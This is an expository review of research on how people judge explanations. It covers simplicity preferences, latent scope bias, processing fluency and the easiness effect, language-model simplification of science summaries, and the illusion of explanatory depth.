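Suppose a patient is sneezing and has a stomach ache. She might have a cold, or she might have both an allergy and a stomach virus. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, use a similar example to separate an explanation's prior probability (how common it is before anyone considers the symptoms) from its fit (how well it predicts them). Bayes' rule combines the two:

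odds after seeing the symptoms = P(cold) / P(allergy and virus) × P(symptoms | cold) / P(symptoms | allergy and virus)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of people have a cold, 10% have an allergy and 2% have a stomach virus. If allergies and stomach viruses are independent, 0.2% of people have both, so the odds start at 50 to 1 in favour of the cold. But colds seldom upset the stomach. If 5% of people with a cold have both symptoms, compared with 80% of people with an allergy and a virus, the symptoms are 16 times as common in the second group, and the odds in favour of the cold fall to about 3 to 1. If only 1% of people with a cold have both symptoms, they are 80 times as common in the second group, and the odds become 8 to 5 in favour of the allergy and virus.

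The simpler explanation has the higher prior probability here because the causes are fairly rare and independent. It can be less probable if one of the two causes in the more complex explanation tends to bring on the other, or if both are common and the single cause is very rare. For example, an 80-year-old with stiff joints and high blood pressure probably has two common conditions rather than one rare disease that produces both.

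Simplicity can also mean being less flexible. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, a 2016 review by Lombrozo, describes this idea, which is called Bayesian Occam's razor. Suppose one passenger thinks a bus is always 5 minutes late. Another thinks it is always late by the same amount, which is equally likely to be any whole number of minutes from 1 to 20. The bus comes 5 minutes late. Both theories allow this, but it was certain under the first and had only a 1/20 chance under the second. If the theories were equally plausible beforehand, the first is now 20 times as probable as the second, although both mention the same number of causes.

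### Several virtues from one formula

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that several qualities people value in explanations correspond to parts of Bayes' rule. They use logarithms, so that the parts add up instead of multiplying:

log P(explanation | facts) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + log prior probability + constant

The constant is the same for every explanation and does not affect comparisons. Descriptiveness is how well the explanation predicts each fact separately. Co-explanation is how much better it predicts the facts together:

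descriptiveness = sum of log P(each fact | explanation)

co-explanation = log [P(all the facts | explanation) / product of P(each fact | explanation)]

For example, suppose a patient has a fever and a rash. One disease causes both symptoms in half of its patients and neither in the rest. A second disease also causes each symptom in half of its patients, but independently. The diseases are equally descriptive, since both give each symptom a probability of 1/2. But the combination is twice as probable under the first disease (1/2) as under the second (1/4), and this difference is entirely due to co-explanation.

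Wojtowicz and DeDeo place simplicity in the prior, along with power and unification, which people can also judge before they have any evidence. Power is how definite an explanation's predictions about individual facts are, and unification is how closely it ties facts together. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that people reason badly when they give these qualities the wrong weight. For instance, a conspiracy theorist may be too impressed by a theory that connects scattered facts through a hidden plot, and care too little that it needs more and more complications to explain away contrary evidence.

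Wojtowicz and DeDeo's account is more secure for descriptiveness and co-explanation, which follow directly from Bayes' rule, than for simplicity. The rule does not determine which priors people should start with, so it allows simple explanations a higher prior without showing that they deserve one. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that power and unification can be vices as well as virtues.

### One disease or two

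In an early study by Read and Marcus-Newhall, people preferred to explain a woman's tiredness, weight gain and upset stomach by pregnancy rather than by a combination of mononucleosis, a lack of exercise and a virus. They may just have been choosing the more probable explanation. Lombrozo (2007) notes in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that, by the participants' own estimates, the single cause was more probable than the combination in every set of materials.

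Lombrozo invented an alien called Treda, who has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes only the spots. When students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the most satisfying explanation.

In the second experiment, 144 students also read how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The disease that caused both symptoms always affected 50 aliens, while the numbers for the other two diseases varied between groups of students. One group read that these two diseases affected 268 and 280 aliens. If the diseases are independent, about 100 aliens should have both (268 × 280 / 750), which makes the two-disease explanation twice as probable as the one-disease explanation. Both explanations predicted the symptoms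 perfectly, so only their prior probabilities mattered. In the third experiment, 108 other students watched slides showing which of 75 aliens had each disease, but saw no totals.

The table shows how many students chose the single disease.

| More probable explanation | Read the numbers | Watched the slides |
|---|---|---|
| One disease (15 times as probable) | 94% | 96% |
| Two diseases (1.1 times) | 89% | 59% |
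| Two diseases (1.5 times) | 61% | – |
| Two diseases (2 times) | 67% | 56% |
| Two diseases (10 times) | 39% | 41% |

Students responded to probability, but most chose the two-disease explanation only when it was ten times as probable as the one-disease explanation. Lombrozo tested no ratios between three and ten, so the turning point could be anywhere in that range. She estimated that students who read the numbers acted, as a group, as if one disease had started out about four times as probable as two (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). For those who watched the slides, the figure was about two.

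These estimates describe groups and may not describe any individual student. Each student made only one choice, and the calculation assumes that the share of students who choose an explanation should match its probability. The results might look much the same if some students worked out the probabilities and others ignored them. Also, in the most extreme condition, two diseases each affected more than 80% of the aliens, which is hard to reconcile with what people know about diseases.

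Much of the preference for simpler explanations seems to come from not knowing how probable the combination of causes is. In a fourth experiment, in which two diseases were 1.5 times as probable as one, some students read that about 73 aliens had both. Only 17% of them chose the single disease, compared with 61% earlier. Asking other students for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one had less effect, and 46% still chose the single disease. Those who did so were more likely to get a separate probability problem wrong. According to the 2016 review, adults showed no preference for simplicity in a version designed for children, where the numbers and causes were easier to grasp.

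People may also care more about whether an explanation sounds believable than about stated frequencies. In five experiments reported in *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power* (Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger, 2017), people rated how well a hypothesis explained the results of an invented study. They gave higher ratings to hypotheses they already found credible, such as a link between steroids and strength, than to ones they did not, such as a link between pizza and immunity to flu. In the researchers' earlier work, numerical base rates had made no difference.

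### Which causes people count

Lombrozo measured simplicity by counting every cause in an explanation. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), noted that people might instead count only root causes, the ones that the explanation leaves unexplained. For example, someone's tiredness and weight loss could be explained by insomnia and a poor appetite, which are two unexplained causes. If the explanation adds that depression caused both, it has three causes but only one root cause.

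The researchers tested this with more alien diseases. In one condition, two diseases together produced the symptoms, and a third disease could cause both of them. Here, 83% of people preferred the explanation with all three diseases to one in which the two had arisen separately. In the other condition, a single disease produced the symptoms, and a second disease could cause it. Adding the second disease made the explanation longer but left it with one root cause, and 44% chose the longer explanation. Neither a general preference for longer causal stories nor a preference for the fewest causes explains both results.

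This experiment had only 36 usable participants, and people may have assumed that two diseases seldom occur together by chance. A second experiment, with 291 people, addressed that possibility by first showing them 120 aliens and the diseases each one had. When the explanations had the same number of root causes, people's choices followed the frequencies they had seen. When the numbers differed, people favoured the explanation with fewer root causes, as if it had started with a probability of 69%, which is close to Lombrozo's earlier estimate from slides. However, Pacer and Lombrozo excluded about half the people they recruited for each experiment, mostly for failing comprehension checks, so the results may not hold for less careful readers.

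A root cause may appeal to people because it is useful. In a further experiment, people preferred it more strongly when it more reliably caused the other two diseases, even though the relative frequency of the two explanations stayed the same. Someone who knows that depression reliably causes both insomnia and a poor appetite can predict both problems, and may be able to relieve both by treating the depression. Only 11% of participants in the first experiment mentioned simplicity when explaining their preference, and even fewer did later.

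### How choosing an explanation affects memory

After choosing an explanation, the students who had watched Lombrozo's slides estimated how common each disease was. The disease that caused both symptoms affected about 7% of the aliens. When having both of the other diseases was twice as probable as having this one, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% among the other students. When having both was ten times as probable, the estimates were 29% and 10%. The second difference alone could be due to chance, but the two results together were clearly significant. Students who chose the single disease did not similarly misjudge how common the other two diseases were.

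Perhaps these students chose the single disease because they had misremembered the slides. To find out, Pacer and Lombrozo had 168 people choose an explanation and estimate the frequencies, in one order or the other. When the evidence did not favour the explanation with fewer root causes, people who chose it overestimated its frequency more if they had chosen before estimating. Committing to an explanation therefore seems to distort people's memory of the evidence, which makes it harder to discover later that they chose wrongly.

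### When more causes seem better

People do not always prefer explanations with fewer causes. Johnson and colleagues propose that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation is probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. They told people about elves with "feverish muffets" and wrinkled ears. One disease could cause both symptoms, and two other diseases could each cause only one of them.

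Some participants judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have the single disease or the other two. They leaned towards the single disease by 2.19 points on a scale that ran five points in each direction. Other participants judged whether an elf with the single disease or an elf with the other two was more likely to develop both symptoms. They leaned towards the elf with two diseases by 1.41 points, although nothing in the description favoured it. If each disease had the same independent chance of causing each of its symptoms, the two elves would be equally likely to develop both.

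In earlier work on curves drawn through scattered data points, Johnson and colleagues similarly found that people thought more complex curves lay closer to the points even when the fit was the same.

Whether people prefer a simpler or more complex explanation seems to depend partly on how reliably the causes produce their effects. If a disease always produces its symptoms, a simple explanation fits perfectly and a more complex one cannot fit better. In one experiment, people favoured an explanation with one disease over one with two by 3.81 points when diseases always caused their symptoms, but by only 2.5 to 3 points when they often did. To keep the two explanations equally good in the second case, the researchers had to make the single disease less likely to cause its symptoms, such as 80% against 90% for each of the other two. Some people may have favoured the single disease less because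 they just compared these percentages, although the preference did not keep shrinking as the gap between them grew.

The subject also matters, because people expect social events to have more causes than physical ones. For physical topics such as ultraviolet waves, people thought a single cause had a higher prior probability, but saw no clear difference in how well one or two causes fitted. For social topics such as teamwork in volleyball, they thought two causes fitted better, but saw no clear difference in prior probability.

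Even so, when the researchers asked which explanation was most likely, people on average favoured the simpler one for every kind of topic, including the social ones. These experiments therefore show that the preference for simplicity can weaken, but not that it generally reverses. Another study, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, gave 544 adults explanations with one of three causal structures. The preference for simplicity was strong when one or two causes explained two independent effects, modest when one or two causes explained a single effect, and reversed for the third structure. People also often prefer more complex explanations in everyday text, where extra causes may add detail.

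### When a preference for simplicity is a mistake

Choosing the simpler explanation is a reasonable default when the explanations fit the evidence about equally well, the causes are probably rare and independent, and there is no better basis for choosing. This is common. Johnson and colleagues point out that nobody, including doctors, has figures for every combination of diseases and symptoms.

Lombrozo's students knew how common each disease was. These frequencies, together with the assumption that the diseases were independent, already accounted for the fact that having two diseases is less likely than having one. Making the single disease four times as probable on top of this counts the same advantage twice. But many of the students probably misjudged the combined probability rather than knowingly preferring an improbable explanation, since few chose the single disease once they knew how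 many aliens had both of the others.

Readers of leaflets and articles rarely get frequencies, and the writer decides which causes to mention. An explanation may look simple because the writer left out causes that matter. It may also trace many separate events to one hidden cause, so it has a single root cause however many links it contains. This may be part of the appeal of conspiracy theories, although Pacer and Lombrozo did not test any.

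### Predictions that nobody has checked

People also tend to avoid explanations that predict effects nobody has checked for yet. In *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010) call the number of such effects an explanation's latent scope. In one of their problems, the disease Vellereum always causes abnormal levels of alanine, while Pythium always causes abnormal levels of both alanine and valine. A patient has abnormal alanine, but the valine result has not come back from the lab.

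Suppose 50 patients have Vellereum, which always causes abnormal alanine, and 50 have Pythium, which always causes abnormal alanine and abnormal valine. Nothing else causes either abnormality. If a doctor knows only that one of these patients has abnormal alanine, the patient has a 50% chance of having each disease. An abnormal valine result would show that the patient has Pythium, and a normal one would rule it out. Until the doctor has that result, the extra abnormality Pythium predicts makes it neither more nor less likely.

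The 25 participants still rated the disease with fewer unchecked effects as more likely, at 0.85 versus 0.40 on a scale from −3 to +3. Changing how common the diseases were made no reliable difference, but a study this small could easily have missed one. In a similar experiment with magic spells, people typed their own answers. They named the spell with fewer unchecked effects 72% of the time, the other spell 7%, and neither 21%. When only the spell with more effects could explain the symptoms, they chose it 95% of the time, so they had understood the task.

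The researchers also used everyday puzzles, such as why Lois painted her nails in the shower. People could say that she was afraid of spilling polish on her bathroom rug, or that she was obsessive-compulsive, which would predict many other habits. Across ten such puzzles, people chose the narrower explanation 64% of the time. This result is weaker evidence, because some of the narrower explanations may have been more plausible.

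One proposed reason for the bias is that people guess the missing result from how common each result is in the general population. They would reason that most people have normal valine, so this patient probably does too, and therefore does not have Pythium. The mistake is to use the rate for the general population. Among patients who have one of these two diseases, half have abnormal valine.

In *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, Stephan (2023) argues from six experiments with 2,200 people that much of the apparent bias is sensible. In a problem from an earlier study, half of a tribe are hunters with spears, and the other half are fishermen with spears and nets. You meet a man with a spear and don't know whether he has a net. A net is hard to miss, so not having seen one is some evidence that he is a hunter. If you would overlook a fisherman's net only 20%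 of the time, the odds are 5 to 1 that the man is a hunter.

Stephan found that the bias depended on how easily people would have noticed the missing feature and on the wording of the question. It was weak at best when people could answer that both explanations were equally likely, and only a minority seemed to reason wrongly.

*The latent scope bias* (Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), a reply, reported two new experiments in which 187 people typed their own answers. People chose the explanation with fewer unchecked effects in 55% of answers when asked for the most satisfying explanation, and in 62% when asked for the most likely one. About a third of the answers did not commit to either explanation, which was the correct response. It also listed 44 studies, including Stephan's, most of which found the bias.

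That list is less decisive than it looks because it counts studies without combining their effect sizes, and nearly all of the 35 earlier studies came from the researchers who wrote the reply and their collaborators. In the two new experiments, participants were not told why some symptoms were unconfirmed, so they could still have taken the missing information as a sign that the symptoms were absent. Evidence is mixed on whether giving a reason removes the bias. Telling people that blood tests were delayed made no difference in an earlier study, but in one of Stephan's experiments the bias was no longer significant when people read that someone had spilled coffee on the lab results.

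On balance, people seem to prefer explanations with fewer unchecked effects, but how strongly depends heavily on the question and the possible answers. This tendency could put people off explanations that are easier to test. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that an explanation is easier to prove wrong when it makes more definite predictions. The Pythium explanation, for example, makes a prediction about valine that the doctor can check, and people counted this against it.

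## Experiments that make explanations easier or harder to read

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before, and laypeople often find a science text more convincing when it uses plain words. Psychologists attribute both findings to fluency, or how easily a reader processes a text. The evidence that fluency increases belief is strong for repetition, mixed for wording and weak for colours and fonts.

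### How ease can pass for truth

Suppose someone who knows little about South America reads that Osorno is in Chile. On the usual account, she notices that the sentence was easy to read, but not why. The print may have been clear, the words common, or she may have seen the sentence last week. She attributes the ease to the statement itself and takes it as a sign that the statement is true. If this account is right, people should rely less on ease once they know where it comes from.

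*Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences* (2002) separates perceptual fluency, the ease of identifying what is on the page, from conceptual fluency, the ease of understanding it. In *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) list contrast, handwriting, fonts, clear sound and familiar accents among the things that affect ease of processing. Short, common words also take less effort than long, rare ones, and repetition can make any statement easier to process. Plain wording can help readers understand an explanation, whereas clearer print only makes the text easier to see.

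### Colours, repetition and rhyme

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements about which country a city was in. Some were in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. Students judged the fainter statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the clearer ones more often.

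Colour had a very small effect on how true the statements seemed, with a Cohen's d of 0.13. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. With an effect this size, the average statement in a clear colour would seem truer than about 55% of those in a faint colour, compared with 50% if colour had no effect.

Clearer print may have no effect on how true a statement seems. In two online studies, *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) found that people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. An unexpected switch from faint to clear print, which an earlier study had found to matter, made no difference either. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than researchers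 had thought.

The evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer is much stronger. In their meta-analysis *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) distinguish two ways to measure the effect: whether people rate a statement truer the second time they meet it, and whether they rate repeated statements truer than new ones. The average effect size was 0.49, nearly four times the one for colour, which means the average repeated statement seems truer than about 69% of new ones. Some of this comes from conscious memory, because people may recall having met the statement and count that in its favour. But repetition also raises belief when they cannot remember where they met it.

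Rhyme makes a sentence easier to process without changing its meaning much. For *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming aphorisms and replaced the last word of each with a synonym that did not rhyme (The American Scholar, *If It Talks Like the Truth*). People judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more accurate than the same saying ending in "unmasks". The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate a saying's form from its content, which supports the idea that people mistake ease of processing for accuracy. Apart from the lack of rhyme, the synonyms may also have been slightly worse choices, since "unmasks" is odder than "reveals".

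Most undergraduates admit to using complicated words to seem intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that this tends to backfire. In three experiments, readers judged writers to be less intelligent when their texts were more complex, and in a fourth, a hard-to-read font had the same effect. In a fifth, when the difficulty had an obvious and irrelevant cause, readers overcorrected and were biased in the opposite direction. However, these experiments measured judgments of the writer, and a reader can think a writer clumsy and still believe the text.

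### Hard-to-read fonts

If easy reading makes people careless, they might take more care with print that is hard to read. In 2007, Alter and colleagues reported that students solved more problems like the bat-and-ball puzzle when the font was hard to read. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved.

Making text harder to read has not reliably improved learning either. Diemand-Yauman and colleagues found in 2011 that hard-to-read fonts helped students learn. Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015) suspected that the fonts had worked by looking unusual and attracting attention, but they found no benefit in three modified replications. Another series of four experiments used actual explanations, of how a toilet flushes and how lightning develops. In the first experiment, the harder text helped people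 apply what they had read, but in the other three it did not.

### Easy science texts and the wish to ask an expert

In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) reported two experiments that made scientific arguments easier or harder to understand. Easy arguments persuaded laypeople more and made them more willing to judge without an expert. Researchers call this the easiness effect.

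*When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) used real articles to study how people judge health claims. Participants were asked to help an imaginary friend with questions such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) reports that 73 Germans each read two articles from the popular press, including the tabloid *Bild*, and two digests for medical professionals. Both kinds of text made readers believe the claims more, but the press articles had a stronger effect and left readers less likely to say they needed an expert. Using real articles made the study more realistic, but the result is harder to interpret because a tabloid and a medical digest differ in much more than difficulty. For example, a digest may mention limitations that would make any sensible reader hesitate.

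Scharrer and colleagues (2021) controlled the content more tightly. They gave 43 German students, all convinced that humans are causing climate change, four short texts about its causes. Two texts attributed climate change to human activity, such as methane emissions, and two to natural factors, such as changes in the sun. Each text was either easy to read or full of technical terms and abbreviations. The table shows average ratings out of 7.

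| | Human cause, easy | Human cause, difficult | Natural cause, easy | Natural cause, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Author's credibility | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Confidence in judging the claim now | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish for more information | 5.02 | 5.63 | 5.30 | 5.33 |
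| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Scharrer and colleagues conclude that ease matters only when a text fits what readers already believe. The last four rows support this, but the first two do not. Between the two agreement ratings, the change in agreement favored easy texts over difficult ones by 0.56 points when the texts blamed humans and by nearly as much, 0.46 points, when they blamed nature. The study had too few students to detect a modest difference between these effects.

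When explaining their judgments, about a third of the students mentioned comprehensibility after reading a difficult text, compared with 14% or fewer after an easy one. Readers evidently notice difficulty more than ease. Those who mentioned difficulty had identified the source of their unease and still counted it against the claim, so they were not making the mistake that the usual account describes. Counting it against the claim may even have been right, since people have less reason to agree with an argument they cannot follow.

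The largest of these experiments, *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023), found no easiness effect on trust. In it, 1,467 people read four short summaries that varied in how easy they were to read and how scientific they sounded. A more scientific style did make texts and their authors seem more trustworthy. The experiment was also preregistered, so its finding on trust deserves considerable weight against the smaller studies.

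Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, did find the effect in animated videos. They turned four psychology abstracts and their plain language summaries into cartoons with a voice-over, and 179 students watched one kind or the other. Those who watched the plain versions rated the studies as more credible (5.16 against 4.56 out of 7). They also felt better able to judge whether the studies were right (3.52 against 3.11), but not significantly more able to make a decision without further information (3.14 against 2.92). Even in the plain-language group, both of these confidence ratings were below the midpoint of the scale.

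Warnings do not seem to remove the easiness effect. Half of the students first watched a 4.5-minute film about the effect and how to resist it, but it did not detectably change their ratings. Salzmann and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which labels warned that fact-checkers disputed a text. The labels made people more sceptical and more eager to consult an expert, but easy texts remained more persuasive than difficult ones.

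Some of the extra confidence may be justified. In an earlier preregistered experiment with 166 people, readers of plain summaries understood the findings more accurately and felt more confident. The studies were real and came from a psychology journal, so believing them a little more was not clearly a mistake. The experiment included no false claims for comparison, so it cannot show whether easier reading makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones.

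### How the results fit with jargon

Technical terms made the difficult climate texts hard to read, yet in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments such terms made circular explanations more satisfying. The two results are compatible because the climate texts, which were nearly 240 words long and described a mechanism, resembled Cruz and Lombrozo's more complete explanations. Those became less satisfying when jargon replaced plain words. Unfamiliar terms seem to help more than they hinder only when an explanation has an obvious gap.

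Jargon also makes writers seem more expert. Results from Jonas and colleagues suggest that sounding scientific can matter more for trust than being easy to read.

### When ease is evidence of truth

In a 2010 paper, Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued that people can be justified in treating a statement's ease of processing as a sign that it is true. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, so if people encounter true statements more often than false ones, the statements that feel easy will more often be true.

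This can hold even when most of what people say is wrong. Suppose 100 people write down which country Osorno is in. Twenty know that it is in Chile, and the other 80 guess, split evenly among eight wrong countries. Someone who reads all the answers sees "Osorno is in Chile" 20 times and each false statement only 10 times, so the true statement will feel the most familiar.

The argument fails when many people make the same error. If the 80 had all copied the same mistake from one website, the reader would meet it four times as often as the truth, so ease would favor the mistake. The argument also fails when ease doesn't depend on how often people have met a claim. If an editor rewrites true and false articles in equally plain words, ease has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it carries no information about which articles are true.

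If people learn from experience that ease goes with truth, they should be able to unlearn it. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught people to associate ease with falsehood. The usual link was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. This makes sense if repetition is a better guide to truth than colour contrast outside the laboratory.

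*Truth feels easy* tested whether true statements are easier to process. Across its experiments, with 712 people in total, participants found statements easier to read when they knew them to be true. But when they didn't know whether a statement was true, true statements were no easier to read than false ones. This is a problem for lay readers, who most need a cue to truth when they don't already know the answer.

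### Clarity as a signal to stop

In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries more about when people stop thinking than about false belief. Nobody can investigate everything, so people need some signal that they have looked into a matter enough. Nguyen argues that the feeling of clarity serves as that signal because it usually accompanies understanding. Anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can therefore get people to stop inquiring too early. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which make scattered events seem to fit together, and the simple scores institutions use to measure complicated things.

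Trout also warned that people who feel they understand will stop looking for a better explanation. Nguyen adds that other people have a motive to create this feeling. If so, clarity is least reliable as a sign of quality when someone wants the questions to stop, and readers cannot tell from the clarity alone that this is the case.

Experiments offer only partial support for the idea that easy texts make people less likely to seek more information. The students in the 2021 climate study had less desire for further information after reading an easy text that fitted their beliefs, but their average rating was still 5.02 out of 7. Ease made no difference for texts that contradicted their beliefs. The version Salzmann's students saw did not affect how likely they were to say they would watch another video or get the paper, and in an earlier experiment plain summaries made people more interested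 in reading the full study. Ease may make people less inclined to ask an expert without reducing their interest in the subject. All of these studies recorded what people said they would do next, and none observed whether they did it. The texts also weren't designed to leave readers with no further questions, as a good conspiracy theory does.

### Summaries simplified by language models

*ReLay* (2026) cites figures showing that medical writers spend an average of more than 165 minutes on one plain language summary, and that a language model can cut the drafting time by over 40%.

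The journal *PNAS* asks authors for a short statement of each paper's significance for non-specialists. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, tested how readers respond to such summaries. Across 34,584 papers, the statements were only slightly simpler than the abstracts (d = 0.31). Markowitz then had OpenAI's GPT-4 write new statements from 800 of the abstracts, and these were simpler than the human ones by a wider margin (d = 0.58).

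In two experiments, making summaries much clearer did little to make scientists seem more credible or trustworthy. In the first, 274 Americans rated scientists based on summaries written by people or by GPT-4. They found the GPT-4 summaries clearer by about 1.5 points out of 7, and the scientists behind them slightly more credible (4.72 against 4.47) and trustworthy (4.70 against 4.42). These small gains may be partly because participants were told to judge by how the summary was written. The second experiment had 250 participants and used 20 pairs of summaries instead of five. The GPT-4 summaries were again clearer, by about 1.1 points, but the gains in credibility and trust were below 0.1 and not significant.

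Readers in both experiments thought the scientists behind the simpler texts were slightly less intelligent. Oppenheimer found the reverse, probably because his long words were unnecessary, while technical terms in *PNAS* usually have a purpose. Readers were also more likely to think a human had written the GPT-4 versions.

People in the second experiment summarised the research more accurately after reading the GPT-4 versions. However, GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o graded the summaries, and may have given higher marks to those that echoed GPT-4's wording. The difference on a multiple-choice question was not significant. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a large randomised study of texts simplified by Google's Gemini, provides better evidence of understanding. Readers of the simplified versions scored about 4 percentage points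 higher on questions overall, and nearly 15 points higher on those about biomedical articles.

Simplification can also remove content. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific training preferred a model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But replacing a term like "NP-hard" with a general phrase made the text less precise, and the researchers had experts edit the results.

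People's trust in a summary may depend on who they think wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers often judged AI-assisted papers to be more polished but less substantive. The reviewers were poor at telling which authors had used AI, and found papers less credible when they suspected it. Readers in Markowitz's experiments tended to suspect the wrong texts, so this kind of suspicion will not protect them.

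A language model can also make an exaggerated claim easier to read without correcting it. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) gave models pairs of medical abstracts. One abstract in each pair had spin, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. When asked to rewrite the abstracts for a ten-year-old, the models tended to keep the spin. A patient who reads the plain version gets the exaggeration without the technical terms that might have prompted her to ask a doctor.

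## Ratings of one's own understanding before and after explaining

People usually lower their rating of how well they understand something after they try to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called the underlying overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants rated their own understanding, not an explanation, but the two judgments are connected. A patient who believes she already knows how vaccines work has little reason to look for a missing step in a leaflet about them. Many researchers have since found the same drop, but they disagree about its cause. Receiving an explanation can instead make people too confident.

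### The original experiment

Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale by studying examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
3. They write a step-by-step explanation of four of these things, in which each step causes the next, and rate their understanding again.
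4. They answer a question that only someone who knows the mechanism could answer, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward, and rate their understanding again.
5. They read an expert's explanation and give a final rating.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate, based on two of the original studies, that the drop had a Cohen's d of 0.49, about as large as the effect of repetition on how true a statement seems. The drop is clear, but it does not mean people go from thinking they are experts to thinking they know nothing.

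Rozenblit and Keil also asked people about facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots) and procedures (such as cooking pasta). People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of any of these. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the illusion as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. This comparison helps rule out some simpler explanations, such as that people become more modest each time they rate themselves. If that were the cause, their ratings for cooking pasta should have fallen too.

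Mills and Keil (2004) adapted the experiment for children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. The second and fourth graders lowered their ratings after trying to explain how devices worked, but not after describing procedures. The kindergartners showed no such clear drop, but they may also have overrated their understanding and failed to notice that their explanations were incomplete. Children of about six often don't notice that a circular explanation is empty when they hear it on its own.

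Education does not remove the illusion either. Gaviria and Corredor describe a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics, such as how wifi works. Perhaps they remembered once understanding thermodynamics and did not notice how much they had forgotten.

### Why first ratings are too high

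Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes, one of which is that people mistake what they can see for what they know. Someone looking at a bicycle can follow the movement from the pedals to the chain to the back wheel, and may think they know the whole sequence from memory. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reports that when Lawson asked people to draw a bicycle or pick out a correct picture of one, most of them, including many experts, got the position of the pedals, chain or frame wrong.

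People may also confuse levels of explanation. Knowing that the slider on a zip pushes the teeth together can feel like knowing how the teeth lock. Finally, people seldom have to explain how things work, and an explanation has no obvious end point, so they rarely find out that they cannot give a good one. Gaps in knowledge of a procedure, such as cooking pasta, are easier to notice because the attempt fails.

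The evidence is mixed on whether seeing a device's parts raises people's ratings of how well they understand it. Rozenblit and Keil found that people gave higher initial ratings to devices with a larger share of visible parts. However, these devices also tend to have fewer parts, so people may actually understand them better. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* avoided this problem by showing 329 students the same 41 devices. Half of the students saw each device whole, and the others saw it with its parts exposed, such as a car with the bonnet up or a stapler in six pieces. Seeing the parts lowered the average rating from 5.37 to 4.22 out of 7. Ratings fell for every device except the spray bottle, which people rated about the same either way.

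Seeing parts may create a false sense of understanding in other cases, but it lowered the ratings here. This is perhaps because a stapler in six pieces doesn't show how the pieces work together, whereas a bicycle does. The pictures may also have reminded students that the question was about how the device works, not how to use it. In a second experiment without pictures, students who had answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms gave lower ratings than students who had answered questions about functions. But lower ratings are not always more accurate. The picture experiment did not measure what students knew about the devices, and a photograph of an engine could make even a fairly knowledgeable driver feel ignorant.

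The illusion cannot come entirely from people confusing knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Rozenblit and Keil also found it for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which people don't operate. It seemed somewhat larger for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that confusing use with understanding plays only a small part.

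Getting the right answer can also hide a poor understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes how someone asked Isaac Newton in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was most likely. Newton calculated the right answer but gave a faulty reason for it, which would have led to wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem.

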